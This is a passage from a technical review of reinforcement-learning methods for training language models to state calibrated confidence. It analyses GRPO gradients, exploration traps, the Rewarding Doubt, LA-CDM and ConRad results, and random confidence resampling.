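Even an honest model incurs the first term, because outcomes are uncertain. The second term follows because every value at least δ away from p adds at least δ² to the loss. In the example, 0.9 is 0.6 away from p, so with δ = 0.6, M is 0.01 and the bound is 0.21 + 0.36 × 0.99 = 0.5664, which equals the model's expected loss. With δ = 0.1, the bound drops to 0.22 and is much less informative.

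This second bound is little more than the definition of the Brier score applied to a narrow distribution. It gives how much worse the model scores by staying at 0.9, but only the bound on the pushes concerns how hard it is for training to move the model away.

### Rare samples and small gradients

Both results use exact expected rewards, as if training could average over infinitely many rollouts. In practice, 0.3 may not appear at all. A value stated once in a hundred rollouts is missing from about 92 percent of groups of eight, and it takes about 300 rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. When all eight rollouts state 0.9, the update leaves the confidence logits unchanged whatever the rewards, because the eight advantages sum to zero and all apply to the same value.

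Wang and colleagues also consider a more favourable case, in which the model draws eight confidence values for the same answer and keeps the one closest to the truth. In the example, the expected squared error of that best draw is still 0.36 × 0.92, or 0.33.

Random variation in the rewards rarely moves the model away from 0.9. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) show why in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. When a softmax policy has concentrated on one action, the usual gradient estimate has both a mean and a variance close to zero. In the example, a rollout that states 0.9 can change the logit of 0.3 by only one hundredth of the rollout's advantage, however noisy the reward. About 99 percent of the expected push toward 0.3 comes from the 1 percent of rollouts that state it. Garg and colleagues propose a different estimator that stays noisy in this situation,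 so the policy drifts at random until it tries something else.

Sampling more rollouts solves the problem of missing values, but it doesn't make the average push any larger. With a million rollouts per question, the estimated push would be very close to 0.0036 every time. Missing values and a small average push are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because the same probability, π_i, determines both how often a value appears and how large its exact gradient is.

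Small gradients can slow learning even without sampling. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation with exact gradients and a deliberately bad starting point, in which the policy spent about eight million iterations near an inferior action. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that learning with exact gradients can be extremely slow even from a favourable start. However, their result concerns long sequences of decisions, and the delay grows with the length of the horizon. It does not carry over to a single choice of confidence, which takes about 150 steps to correct in the example above.

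The choice of remedy depends on which problem is present. Larger groups help only with missing samples, and replacing stated confidences at random supplies those samples directly. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on a broad range of confidences helps with both problems because it raises the probabilities of rarely stated values.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the signal from a rare value. Suppose eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, and seven state 0.9 while one states 0.3. The seven earn −0.81 each, and the other earns −0.09. After subtracting the group average, the rollout that stated 0.3 has an advantage of 0.63. The standard deviation is 0.24, so the division raises the advantage to 2.65.

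*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of agents trained on long tasks, shows that a lone success in a group of n gets an advantage of √(n − 1). The figure depends on the formula for the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses the version that divides by n − 1 instead of n, and gets 2.47 for a group of eight.

The division also amplifies trivial differences, so it gives a large advantage to an unusual rollout even if that rollout is only slightly better than the rest of its group. If the odd rollout had stated 0.89 instead of 0.3, its reward would have been only 0.02 higher than the others', but its advantage would still have been 2.65. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves a related result for right-or-wrong rewards, that every group containing both right and wrong answers has the same total squared advantage after the division.

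When the shared answer is right, the lone 0.3 scores lower than the others and gets −2.65. But the answer is wrong 70 percent of the time, so the average is still positive. Across all groups of eight, including those without a 0.3, the division raises the expected push toward 0.3 from about 0.003 to 0.010.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge dividing by the standard deviation but treat it as fixed, so that their bound holds up to a positive factor. That factor grows as the distribution narrows, because a narrower distribution produces less varied rewards. In small groups this hardly changes the conclusion, because a value half as common still appears in about half as many groups, so its push shrinks roughly in proportion to its probability. In very large groups, the push would shrink only with the square root of the probability. In the example it would be about 0.04, eleven times the exact push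 without the division.

The difference arises because a small group of samples cannot reflect how rare a value is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the true standardized advantage of a success grows without limit as successes become rarer. A success with a probability of 1 percent has a true advantage of 9.9, but the advantage computed from a group of eight can never exceed 2.65.

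The division can make the push larger but point it in the wrong direction. When one rollout differs from seven identical ones, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so 0.3 gains on average whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the Brier rule, however, 0.3 is better than 0.9 up to a true probability of 0.6, the midpoint between them. At a true probability of 0.55, the division therefore makes training push the model away from 0.3, the better value. Ye and colleagues derived this distortion, and their formula gives an effective target of 0.65 in this case.

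Ye and colleagues also measured the distortion in a full-sized model. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to forecast news events with and without the division, first using the Brier reward and then the logarithmic one. With the division, both scores got worse during training because the model's probabilities became too extreme, even though its top forecast was correct about as often. *Cord* (2026), which trains models to choose the order in which they fill in text, leaves out the division for a more general reason. The standard deviation depends on the response whose advantage it scales, so dividing by it may bias the gradient estimate.

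The figure of 2.65 also depends on the eight answers being all right or all wrong. Suppose three are right and five are wrong, the reward includes one point for a correct answer, and one wrong answer has a confidence of 0.3 while the other seven answers have 0.9. The right answers earn 0.99, and four of the wrong ones earn −0.81. The standard deviation is now 0.83, nearly all of it due to correctness, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages by a factor of only 1.2. Wang and colleagues discarded groups with only right or only wrong answers in several of their runs, so those runs would have lacked most of the enlargement.

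### Values above and between

Real models choose among more than two values. In the runs that Wang and colleagues started from an unmodified model, eight rollouts on the same question contained up to about five different confidence values on average, which is far from one value having a probability of 0.99. For such a model, the limit of 2qΔ on the total push is loose, but the limit of π_i Δ on each rare value still applies. Training can also quickly move a model toward the better of its common values. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.90 gets a reward 0.12 higher than stating 0.99, so a model that often states both moves readily to 0.90 while the push toward 0.3 remains weak.

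Making an intermediate value available can move the model away from an overconfident value sooner but delay its arrival at the honest one. Suppose the model states 0.9 with probability 0.94, 0.7 with probability 0.05 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The push on 0.7 is 0.0093 and the push on 0.3 is 0.0035. If training follows the exact gradient with the same step size as in the table above, the model states 0.9 less than half the time after about 60 steps, compared with 150 when 0.7 was not available. But it has mostly moved to 0.7, and it takes about 290 steps to state 0.3 half the time, nearly twice as long as without 0.7.

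*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives a more extreme example with the same starting probabilities. The three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second action gains fastest at first because it is five times as common as the best one and almost as good. Ordinary policy gradient then needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. Mei and Osband analyse an update that Osband introduced in an earlier paper, which gives more weight to actions that are both rare and better than average. They prove that, under this update, every action better than the dominant one helps the policy reach the best one. The ordinary update lacks this guarantee, as the example with 0.7 illustrates.

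Values worse than the dominant one are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the model states 1.0 instead of 0.7 in 5 percent of rollouts. Stating 1.0 earns even less than stating 0.9, so it lowers the average reward and gives 0.9 a positive advantage. The push on 0.9 is then +0.0027, not far below the +0.0036 on 0.3. Training therefore begins by reinforcing the wrong value, which Mei and Osband call self-trapping. This is a realistic worry for stated confidence, since the models Dai and Wang tested mostly chose among a few values near the top of the scale.

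Wang and colleagues' formula correctly gives the push at a single moment in each of these cases. Their theorem does not describe the combined effect of many successive pushes, so it does not cover the detour through 0.7 or how long the model takes to complete it.

### Parameters shared across questions

The theorem also assumes that training can adjust the logits separately for each question. A language model computes them from weights shared across all questions, so learning from one question changes the confidence it states on others.

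Generalization across questions could largely solve the problem of missing samples. Wang and colleagues trained on batches of 64 groups with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per batch. If 1 percent of rollouts state a confidence of 0.3, a batch contains about five of them, and the chance of having none is only 0.6 percent. A model that learns from these few rollouts to state lower confidence on hard questions in general does not need to try 0.3 on each question.

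But sharing weights across questions can also cancel the signal. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, and the model responds to them all in the same way. The push toward 0.3 on the hard questions is 0.0036, and the push away from it on the easy ones is exactly as large, so training leaves the model unchanged. What the model can learn depends on how well its internal activity separates the two kinds of question, and evidence from small models suggests it does so at least partly.

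Adam, an optimizer commonly used to train neural networks, scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small gradient does not always produce a small update. It is unclear how much this helps the model learn to state its confidence, because the same weights also receive gradients from the long reasoning that precedes the stated confidence.

Mei and Osband tested whether the trap persists in a network with shared weights. They first trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number, for anywhere from one step to 10,000. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it the right digits. After 10,000 steps of ordinary policy gradient, the error was higher the longer the network had been trained on the wrong answer. With Osband's update, the error hardly depended on how long that earlier training had lasted. Shared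 weights therefore did not remove the trap, at least in a network far smaller than a language model. Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which Osband's update settles on an inferior policy and ordinary policy gradient does not, so proofs about separate logits need not hold for real networks.

### Signs of suppression in full-sized runs

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's outputs less varied over time, which would keep rarely stated confidence values rare. Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) report in *Back to Basics* that GRPO keeps reinforcing the most likely lines of reasoning at the expense of other correct ones. Stated confidence stayed within a narrow range in Wang and colleagues' run with the combined reward and in runs with two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. During these runs, the expected calibration error fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14,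 but the AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

In the final tests, however, training Qwen3-8B with the combined reward raised its average AUROC on eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82, so a narrow starting distribution did not prevent the model from learning to discriminate between right and wrong answers. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that training kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. An AUROC measured on those questions would miss much of the model's progress in separating easy questions from hard ones.

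Even so, the trained model lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

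## Rewarding Doubt and its medical successors

After training, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B still overstated its confidence on hard problems. An older method, Rewarding Doubt, had already taught a model of the same size to state low confidence, apparently without special help in exploring. A group at the Technical University of Munich released it in March 2025, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR 2026. The group also used the same kind of reward in two medical systems, one for diagnosis and one for radiology reports.

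### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Rewarding Doubt generates each response in two steps. The model first answers the question, and generation stops just before it states its confidence. The model then takes the question and answer as fixed input and writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. A checker grades the answer, the reward combines that grade with the confidence number, and PPO updates the model on the number alone.

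Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with an accepted answer had an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer with the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's. The model therefore learns how likely its answer is to pass this test, which is close but not identical to how likely the answer is to be true.

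Since the answer receives no update, training gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and state a confidence of 0. In the March 2025 version, Bani-Harouni and colleagues still added a bonus of 0.25 for correct answers to prevent this, then repeated the training without it. As the gradient formula predicts, the bonus barely changed the ECE, which was 0.023 with it and 0.022 without it.

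The answer stays fixed only within a single training example. The same weights generate the next answer, so training could still have changed the model's accuracy on trivia, but accuracy was 63.1 percent both before and after.

This design resembles the single choice among K values in the gradient analysis above. The model picks one of eleven numbers and is rewarded immediately, so the credit isn't spread over a long chain of reasoning. PPO's value model also has the answer as input when it predicts the reward. A single stated confidence can therefore get its own advantage.

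### What each confidence earns

The reward is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the logarithmic rule proved proper in the first section. The program keeps c between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. (A formula in the appendix of the ICLR version has an upper bound where wrong answers need a lower bound, so it would still take the logarithm of zero for a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 10.) The program then rescales the reward to run from −1 to 1. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes the rescaling is linear.

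| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right, rescaled | Wrong, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | −0.001 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −6.91 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 increases the reward by 0.03 when the answer is right and reduces it by 1.33 when the answer is wrong. Stating 10 therefore gives a higher expected reward than stating 9 only when the chance of being right is above about 98 percent.

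Below 9 the reward is much flatter. A model that is right 63 percent of the time earns 0.26 on average if it always states 10, 0.73 if it always states 9, 0.79 for 8 and 0.81 for 6. The model therefore has a very strong incentive to stop stating 10, but its reward increases little if it moves from 8 to 6 for every question. Most of the remaining reward comes from stating different numbers on different questions.

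The group trained small add-on matrices with about 42 million parameters, compared with eight billion in the full model, for two passes through the TriviaQA questions. Each run took seven days on one graphics processor. A response in the wrong format earned a reward of −3, lower than the reward for any confidence value.

### Results on trivia, lists and new subjects

On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Rewarding Doubt compares its method with several other ways of obtaining confidence estimates. Self-consistency samples ten lines of reasoning and measures how much their answers agree. LACIE trains a model on preferences from a simulated listener, who accepts or rejects its answers. PPO-M, from Leng and colleagues, retrains the reward model used in preference training so that it favours confidence that matches correctness. A trained probe,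 which is a small neural network, predicts whether an answer is correct from the activations of the model's 24th layer.

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 |
| LACIE | 0.120 | 0.720 |
| Self-consistency | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The probe is the most interesting competitor because it learns from right-or-wrong labels and never has to explore by sampling confidences. It was very slightly better calibrated than the model's stated confidences, but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. That is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which here got at least as much information about correctness into a written number as supervised training got out of one layer.

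I would not read the AUROC gap as a contest between training methods, however.

The probe reads a single layer, while reinforcement learning adjusts weights throughout the model. The probe's model also answered a slightly different prompt and got 59 percent of the questions right, so the two methods rated different sets of answers.

The trained model then faced two multiple-choice tests it had not trained on: CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and MedQA, which covers medicine.

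| Test | Measure | Before training | Trained probe | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ECE | 0.282 | 0.482 | 0.293 |
| CommonsenseQA | AUROC | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.639 |
| MedQA | ECE | 0.448 | 0.210 | 0.115 |
| MedQA | AUROC | 0.508 | 0.551 | 0.665 |

Rewarding Doubt transferred better than the probe on every measure, but its AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.67 were well below the 0.86 on trivia. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA did not improve, and overconfidence cannot be the whole reason. The trained model answered 71.6 percent of those questions correctly, so stating 10 every time would have given an ECE of about 0.284, lower than the one measured. Some of its stated confidences must therefore have been too low. Since they now spread over a wide range, the model had probably become too cautious about multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier than in open trivia.

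QAMPARI poses questions with several correct answers, such as a list of films by one director. The model listed about 3.4 answers per question, and the program then prompted it for a separate confidence in each. Training lowered the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. The probe reached an ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.648. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained for 32,000 steps instead of 24,000 and reported a worse ECE of 0.106 but a better AUROC of 0.727. A model trained only on single answers also improved on the lists, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662.

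The ICLR version adds Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, and the method left Qwen-2.5 less well calibrated than the others. Poor exploration could explain this, but so could differences between model families in how clearly their activations separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on Qwen3-8B, a later Qwen model.

### A wide spread in some runs and a single value in others

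In a March 2025 paper, Bani-Harouni and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B almost always stated a confidence of 8 or higher before training, and that afterwards its confidences covered a much wider range, including low values. But training occasionally produced a model that stated the same confidence on every question.

The wide spread is good evidence that a model can learn to state low confidence even if its starting distribution is concentrated on high values. "Almost always" allows for a few lower values, and the training run was long enough to sample them many times. The published QAMPARI run took 24,000 steps with a batch size of eight. If each item in a batch produced one confidence value, the model stated about 192,000 of them, and a value with a probability of one in a thousand would have appeared roughly 190 times. What the model learned from those cases could then generalize to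 other questions, because the same weights are used for all of them.

But the histograms pool confidences across questions, so they don't show how much the confidence varies on any one question. If a model always stated 3 on hard questions and 9 on easy ones, its histogram would look broad even though the model had stopped exploring.

The collapsed runs show that a model can also lose variety in its stated confidences during training. It then has almost no way to recover, because training barely changes the probability of values it rarely states. The group attributed the collapse to unstable training and suggested changing the reward or adding constraints to keep confidences diverse.

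A model can get stuck stating the same confidence for every answer. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.36 chance on the other half, which averages to its TriviaQA accuracy of 0.63. Before rescaling, always stating 9 gives an average reward of −0.92 per answer. Always stating 6 gives −0.66, and the model can make that change without knowing which questions are hard. Stating 9 on the easy half and 4 on the hard half gives −0.49. Moving from 9 to 6 on every question therefore gains 0.26, while then separating easy questions from hard ones gains another 0.17. A model that settles firmly on 6 before it learns to tell the questions apart will miss the second gain.

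Knowing which confidence value the failed runs settled on would help explain why they failed. A run stuck at 9 would never have moved away from the model's original behavior, while a run stuck at 6 would have explored enough to find its average accuracy and then stopped too early. The paper doesn't report these values or how many runs failed, so the method's success rate is unknown. The main results come from runs that did not collapse, so they are better evidence of what training can achieve than of how reliably it does so.

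The ICLR version drops the remark about collapse and describes no new safeguard. Neither version mentions an exploration aid, such as replacing stated confidences at random. PPO's optional bonus for varied choices might have helped, but neither version gives a setting for it.

### Confidence in a diagnosis

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the reward to a system called LA-CDM. The system works through the records of 2,400 emergency patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. A hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and states its confidence from 0 to 10. A decision agent reads both and either orders another test or gives a diagnosis. Both agents use the same Qwen-2.5-7B weights, with different prompts.

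Training alternates between three goals, with 100 steps on each. It improves the choice of tests with reinforcement learning, then the hypothesis with supervised learning, then the confidence with the logarithmic reward. The hypothesis counts as correct if it matches the patient's recorded diagnosis. GRPO replaces PPO. The group found this rotation much more stable than pursuing all three goals at once, which may matter because some earlier runs with this reward had collapsed.

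The hypothesis agent's ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.037. The initial error was so small that this is a weak test of whether a model can escape overconfidence. The confidence training also may not have caused the improvement, because the share of correct hypotheses rose from 75.7 to 81.9 percent over the same period. If the model was overconfident at the start and kept stating the same confidence levels, that rise alone could have lowered ECE by up to 0.062, more than the observed drop of 0.032.

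ECE also does not show whether the agent learned to state lower confidence when its hypothesis was wrong. An agent that was right 81.9 percent of the time and always stated a confidence of 8 would have an ECE of 0.019, better than the trained system's. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report no AUROC for the hypotheses. A version they trained without the hypothesis agent had an average accuracy of 78.5 percent across the four diseases, compared with 82.3 percent for the full system. That version lacked both the hypotheses and the confidences, so the comparison does not isolate the value of calibration. The paper describes no exploration aid.

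### Confidence in a radiology report

The second medical system, ConRad, started from far worse calibration. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma, a four-billion-parameter medical model, to write a report on a chest X-ray and then rate its confidence in the report from 0 to 10. Like LA-CDM, ConRad uses GRPO, and it updates only the confidence.

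A report is rarely just right or wrong, so ConRad replaces the yes-or-no mark with a score s between 0 and 1. The score comes from GREEN, a metric in which a language model compares the report with a radiologist's and weighs matching findings against significant errors. Leaving out a constant factor, the reward is

s log c + (1 − s) log(1 − c).

The expected reward is the earlier formula with the probability p replaced by the report's expected score, so the model maximizes the reward it can expect by stating that score as its confidence. A confidence of 3 previously meant a 30 percent chance of being right, but it now means an expected score of 0.3.

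Training on 3,000 examples lowered the ECE from 0.642 to 0.106. The table also shows how well the model distinguishes better reports from worse ones, measured by the correlation between its stated confidence and the GREEN score.

| Method | ECE | Correlation with report score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
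| Trained probe | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

The correlation is more informative than the ECE. The reports scored only 0.252 on average, so a model that always stated 3 would have had an ECE of about 0.05, half of ConRad's.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the target number, so it does not depend on the model sampling low values. It still did worse than reinforcement learning. A shortage of low samples was evidently not the main obstacle here, because it should have hurt ConRad's results more than those of supervised fine-tuning.

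One likely reason is that the model could move down the scale in small steps. For a report with an expected score of 0.25, the reward is −1.75 for stating 9, −1.26 for 8, −0.99 for 7 and −0.69 for 5, and it keeps rising until 3. A model that states 9 can therefore reach 3 gradually by trying 8 now and then, and later 7, without having to find 3 directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that ConRad gives its highest probability to one confidence value and progressively less to the values on either side, as such a descent requires. They say that reinforcement learning preserves this ordering and supervised fine-tuning disrupts it.

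The graded score makes each of these steps more reliable. If a report scores 0.25, stating a confidence of 8 always earns more reward than stating 9. With a yes-or-no mark and a 25 percent chance of being right, 8 earns more than 9 only when the answer is wrong, so the comparison favours the worse value one time in four.

A second version of ConRad states a confidence after every sentence, and each sentence is marked yes or no for whether the radiologist's report supports it. The ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and the AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. Supervised fine-tuning, which could only copy the yes-or-no marks, barely changed either figure. One can infer how the distribution of confidences changed by using the number of sentences above several confidence thresholds.

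| Stated confidence | Share of sentences before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0.8% | 26.6% |
| 6 or 7 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| 8 or 9 | 61.1% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 0.8% |

Before training, only about one sentence in 120 had a confidence below 6. One pass through 1,500 examples raised that share to more than one in four, without any exploration aid that the paper mentions. The model was still overconfident after training. The radiologists' reports supported about 47 percent of the sentences with a confidence of 6 or more, and about 64 percent of the 53 sentences with a confidence of 10.

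The sentence version also gives the model a less precise training signal. Its reward is the average over all the sentences in a report, and GRPO normally applies one advantage to the whole response, so a well-judged confidence of 3 in a report full of poorly judged 9s can become less likely along with them. Rewarding Doubt avoided this on QAMPARI by asking for each confidence in a separate query.

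GRPO introduces another source of noise in both versions. The responses in a group contain different reports, so their rewards differ partly because some reports are easier to rate than others. PPO's value model can adjust for this, but GRPO's group average cannot. The researchers also multiplied the reward by 100. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, this doesn't affect how correctly formatted responses compare with each other, and only makes the fixed penalty for bad formatting smaller relative to the other rewards.

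ConRad stayed calibrated on IU-Xray, a set of chest X-rays from another source, with an ECE of 0.034 compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. Agreement with doctors was more modest. Three doctors rated every sentence in 50 reports, and the rank correlation between their average rating and the stated confidence rose from 0.07 to 0.27. The AUROC for distinguishing reports in which they accepted every sentence from the other reports rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

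## Replacing stated confidences at random with decaying probability

ConRad probably learned low confidences by moving down the scale in small steps, which works only if the model already states an 8 or a 7 sometimes. Random confidence resampling is a blunter remedy that does not depend on what the model states. The training program replaces some of the model's stated confidences with randomly drawn values and bases the reward on the drawn values. The probability of replacing a confidence, called the exploration rate ε, decreases during training.

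The technique has no clear published origin. Bani-Harouni and colleagues do not describe it in the March 2025, May 2025 or February 2026 version of Rewarding Doubt, or in their papers on LA-CDM and ConRad. Rewarding Doubt is relevant because some of its runs collapsed to a single confidence value. All three projects have public code, which could contain steps that the papers leave out. None of the papers compares otherwise identical runs with and without the technique (an ablation), so they don't show which starting rate, schedule or range of values works well. The support for random resampling therefore comes from arithmetic and from experiments with related methods. The rate of 0.2 in the examples below is only an illustration.

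### The procedure

For a model that states a whole number from 0 to 10, one training step goes as follows.

1. The model answers a question and stops before stating its confidence.
2. The model states a confidence, for example 9.
3. With probability ε, the program replaces the 9 with a number drawn evenly from the eleven values, for example 3.
4. A checker marks the answer, and the scoring rule computes the reward for the number now in the response.
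5. The program computes the advantage and updates the model as if the model had written that number itself.
6. The program lowers ε for the next step.

The answer stays the same, so the random value gets the reward the model would have earned by stating it. If the answer is wrong, replacing a confidence of 9 with 3 changes the Brier reward from −0.81 to −0.09, and the update makes 3 more likely.

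The program has to replace the whole number rather than a single token, because Rewarding Doubt treats confidence as a short sequence of tokens that ends with a stop token. A 1 followed by a stop token states a much lower confidence than a 1 followed by a 0.

### Epsilon-greedy exploration

The idea comes from the epsilon-greedy method, one of the oldest ways to explore in reinforcement learning. The learner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Researchers often study this method on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. Choosing a confidence for a finished answer is a bandit problem with eleven options.

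Epsilon-greedy exploration is less common in language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), they explore mainly through random token sampling, which developers adjust with the sampling temperature and rewards for varied output. One exception is *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which includes epsilon-greedy among several exploration methods for language models choosing between ten bandit options. It keeps ε at 0.1 during both training and evaluation.

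*Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reduces exploration over time, by starting training at a high sampling temperature and lowering it linearly to a final value. It likens this to the decreasing exploration rate that Mnih and colleagues used in 2015. Temperature affects every token the model writes, whereas randomly replacing the stated confidence leaves the reasoning and the answer unchanged.

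Epsilon-greedy exploration usually accompanies algorithms that estimate how much reward each action earns, and such an estimate is equally good whether the learner or a random number generator chose the action. Here the model is trained with a policy gradient, which is computed on the assumption that the samples come from the model's own probabilities. Replacing stated confidences at random breaks that assumption, which is the source of both the method's benefit and its main risk.

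### Why rare values gain ground

Let π_i be the model's own probability of stating value i, and let K be the number of values. With replacement, the value appears with probability

b_i = (1 − ε)π_i + ε/K.

When ε is 0.2 and there are eleven possible values, the second term is 0.2/11, so every value appears at least 1.8 percent of the time. A value that the model would otherwise state once in 10,000 responses then appears about 180 times as often.

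The effect on training follows from the softmax gradient derived earlier. A rollout with value j moves the logit of value i by its advantage times (1 − π_i) if i and j are the same, and by its advantage times −π_i otherwise. Suppose the baseline is the average reward of the values actually used, J_b = Σ_j b_j u_j, where u_j is the expected reward of value j. The advantages then average to zero, the terms in π_i cancel, and the expected push is

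b_i(u_i − J_b).

This is the earlier formula with the new sampling probabilities in place of the model's own.

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model states 9 with probability 0.999 and each of the other ten values with probability 0.0001. Under the Brier rule, replacement increases the push toward 3 from 0.000036 to 0.0058, or about 160-fold. The increase is slightly less than 180-fold because the random values also raise the average reward, with which the reward for 3 is compared.

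If each training step adds exactly the computed push to the logits, the model needs roughly 3,700 steps without replacement before it states 9 less than half the time. With ε fixed at 0.2, it needs about 150. By then it states 3 only about 7 percent of the time, because the random draws have raised all the values from 0 to 6 by similar amounts, and it learns to prefer 3 only much later.

### Importance weighting cancels the gain

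There is a standard way to repair a policy gradient when the samples come from the wrong distribution. Importance weighting multiplies each sample's contribution by the model's own probability of the value divided by the probability with which the value was actually drawn, π_i/b_i. In the expected update, b_i then cancels:

Σ_i b_i × (π_i/b_i) × (u_i − J_b) × ∇log π_i = Σ_i π_i(u_i − J_b)∇log π_i.

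The right-hand side is the original gradient with J_b as the baseline instead of the model's own average reward. This change makes no difference when the weights are exact, because the baseline is constant. For example, a 3 appears about 180 times as often but gets about 1/180 of the weight.

| | No replacement | Replacement without weights | Replacement with exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with a 3 | 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
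| Weight on each 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.0055 |
| Groups of eight with more than one value | 0.8% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected push toward 3 | 0.000036 | 0.0058 | 0.000036 |

With exact weights, replacement still fixes the shortage of samples, which makes the estimate of the small push less erratic, but the push stays small. The large speed-up comes only if the program omits the weights, as in step 5 above, or limits them. One compromise is to use the square root of each weight, so that a 3 counts as if it made up about 0.14 percent of rollouts, 14 times its natural share.

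Once the checker has marked the answer, the program can use the scoring rule to calculate the reward for all eleven confidence values, without random draws. So when the model writes its confidence last, unweighted replacement mainly makes rare values count for more and adds little information about their rewards.

### Values that beat a random draw

Omitting the weights also removes the guarantee of reaching the best value. With exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient on a single choice eventually reaches it, however slowly, but the unweighted update can settle on a worse value.

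To see how, suppose the model states value j almost every time, while a better value i exists. Let ū be the average expected reward of an evenly drawn random value. If j earns more than ū, the random draws lower the baseline and give j a positive advantage. Comparing the pushes on the two logits shows that j gains on i whenever

(1 − ε)(u_j − ū) > (u_i − u_j)/K.

The left side is how much better j is than a random draw, and the right side is how far j falls short of the better value, divided by K. Because of this division, a value only slightly better than a random draw is often enough to trap the model.

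The table applies this condition with ε at 0.2. The logarithmic rows use Rewarding Doubt's limits of 0.001 and 0.999 on stated confidence.

| Scoring rule and values drawn | Chance of being correct | Value the model states | Its expected reward | Average for a random value | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0 to 10 | 0.30 | 9 | −0.57 | −0.35 | Model leaves 9 |
| Brier, 0 to 10 | 0.30 | 6 | −0.30 | −0.35 | Model stays at 6 |
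| Brier, 0 to 10 | 0.60 | 9 | −0.33 | −0.35 | Model stays at 9 |
| Logarithmic, 0 to 10 | 0.63 | 9 | −0.92 | −1.35 | Model stays at 9 |
| Logarithmic, 1 to 9 | 0.63 | 9 | −0.92 | −0.88 | Model leaves 9 |

A model that always states 9 therefore moves away from 9 only on fairly hard questions. If replacements are drawn from all eleven values, these are questions where its chance of being correct is below about 0.59 under the Brier rule or 0.47 under the logarithmic rule. This may be tolerable if the model can tell its hard questions from its easy ones, because it would then lower its confidence where the error is largest. The problem is worse if the model treats all questions alike. Llama-3-8B got 63 percent of the TriviaQA questions right, which is above both thresholds, so unweighted replacement over the full scale would initially strengthen a habit of always stating 9.

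The same reasoning applies to the collapsed runs of Rewarding Doubt. If one of them had settled on 6, which is close to the model's average accuracy, 6 would have earned a clearly higher average reward than a random draw, and replacement would have reinforced the collapse. Replacement is better suited to preventing a collapse while the model still states several values than to reversing one.

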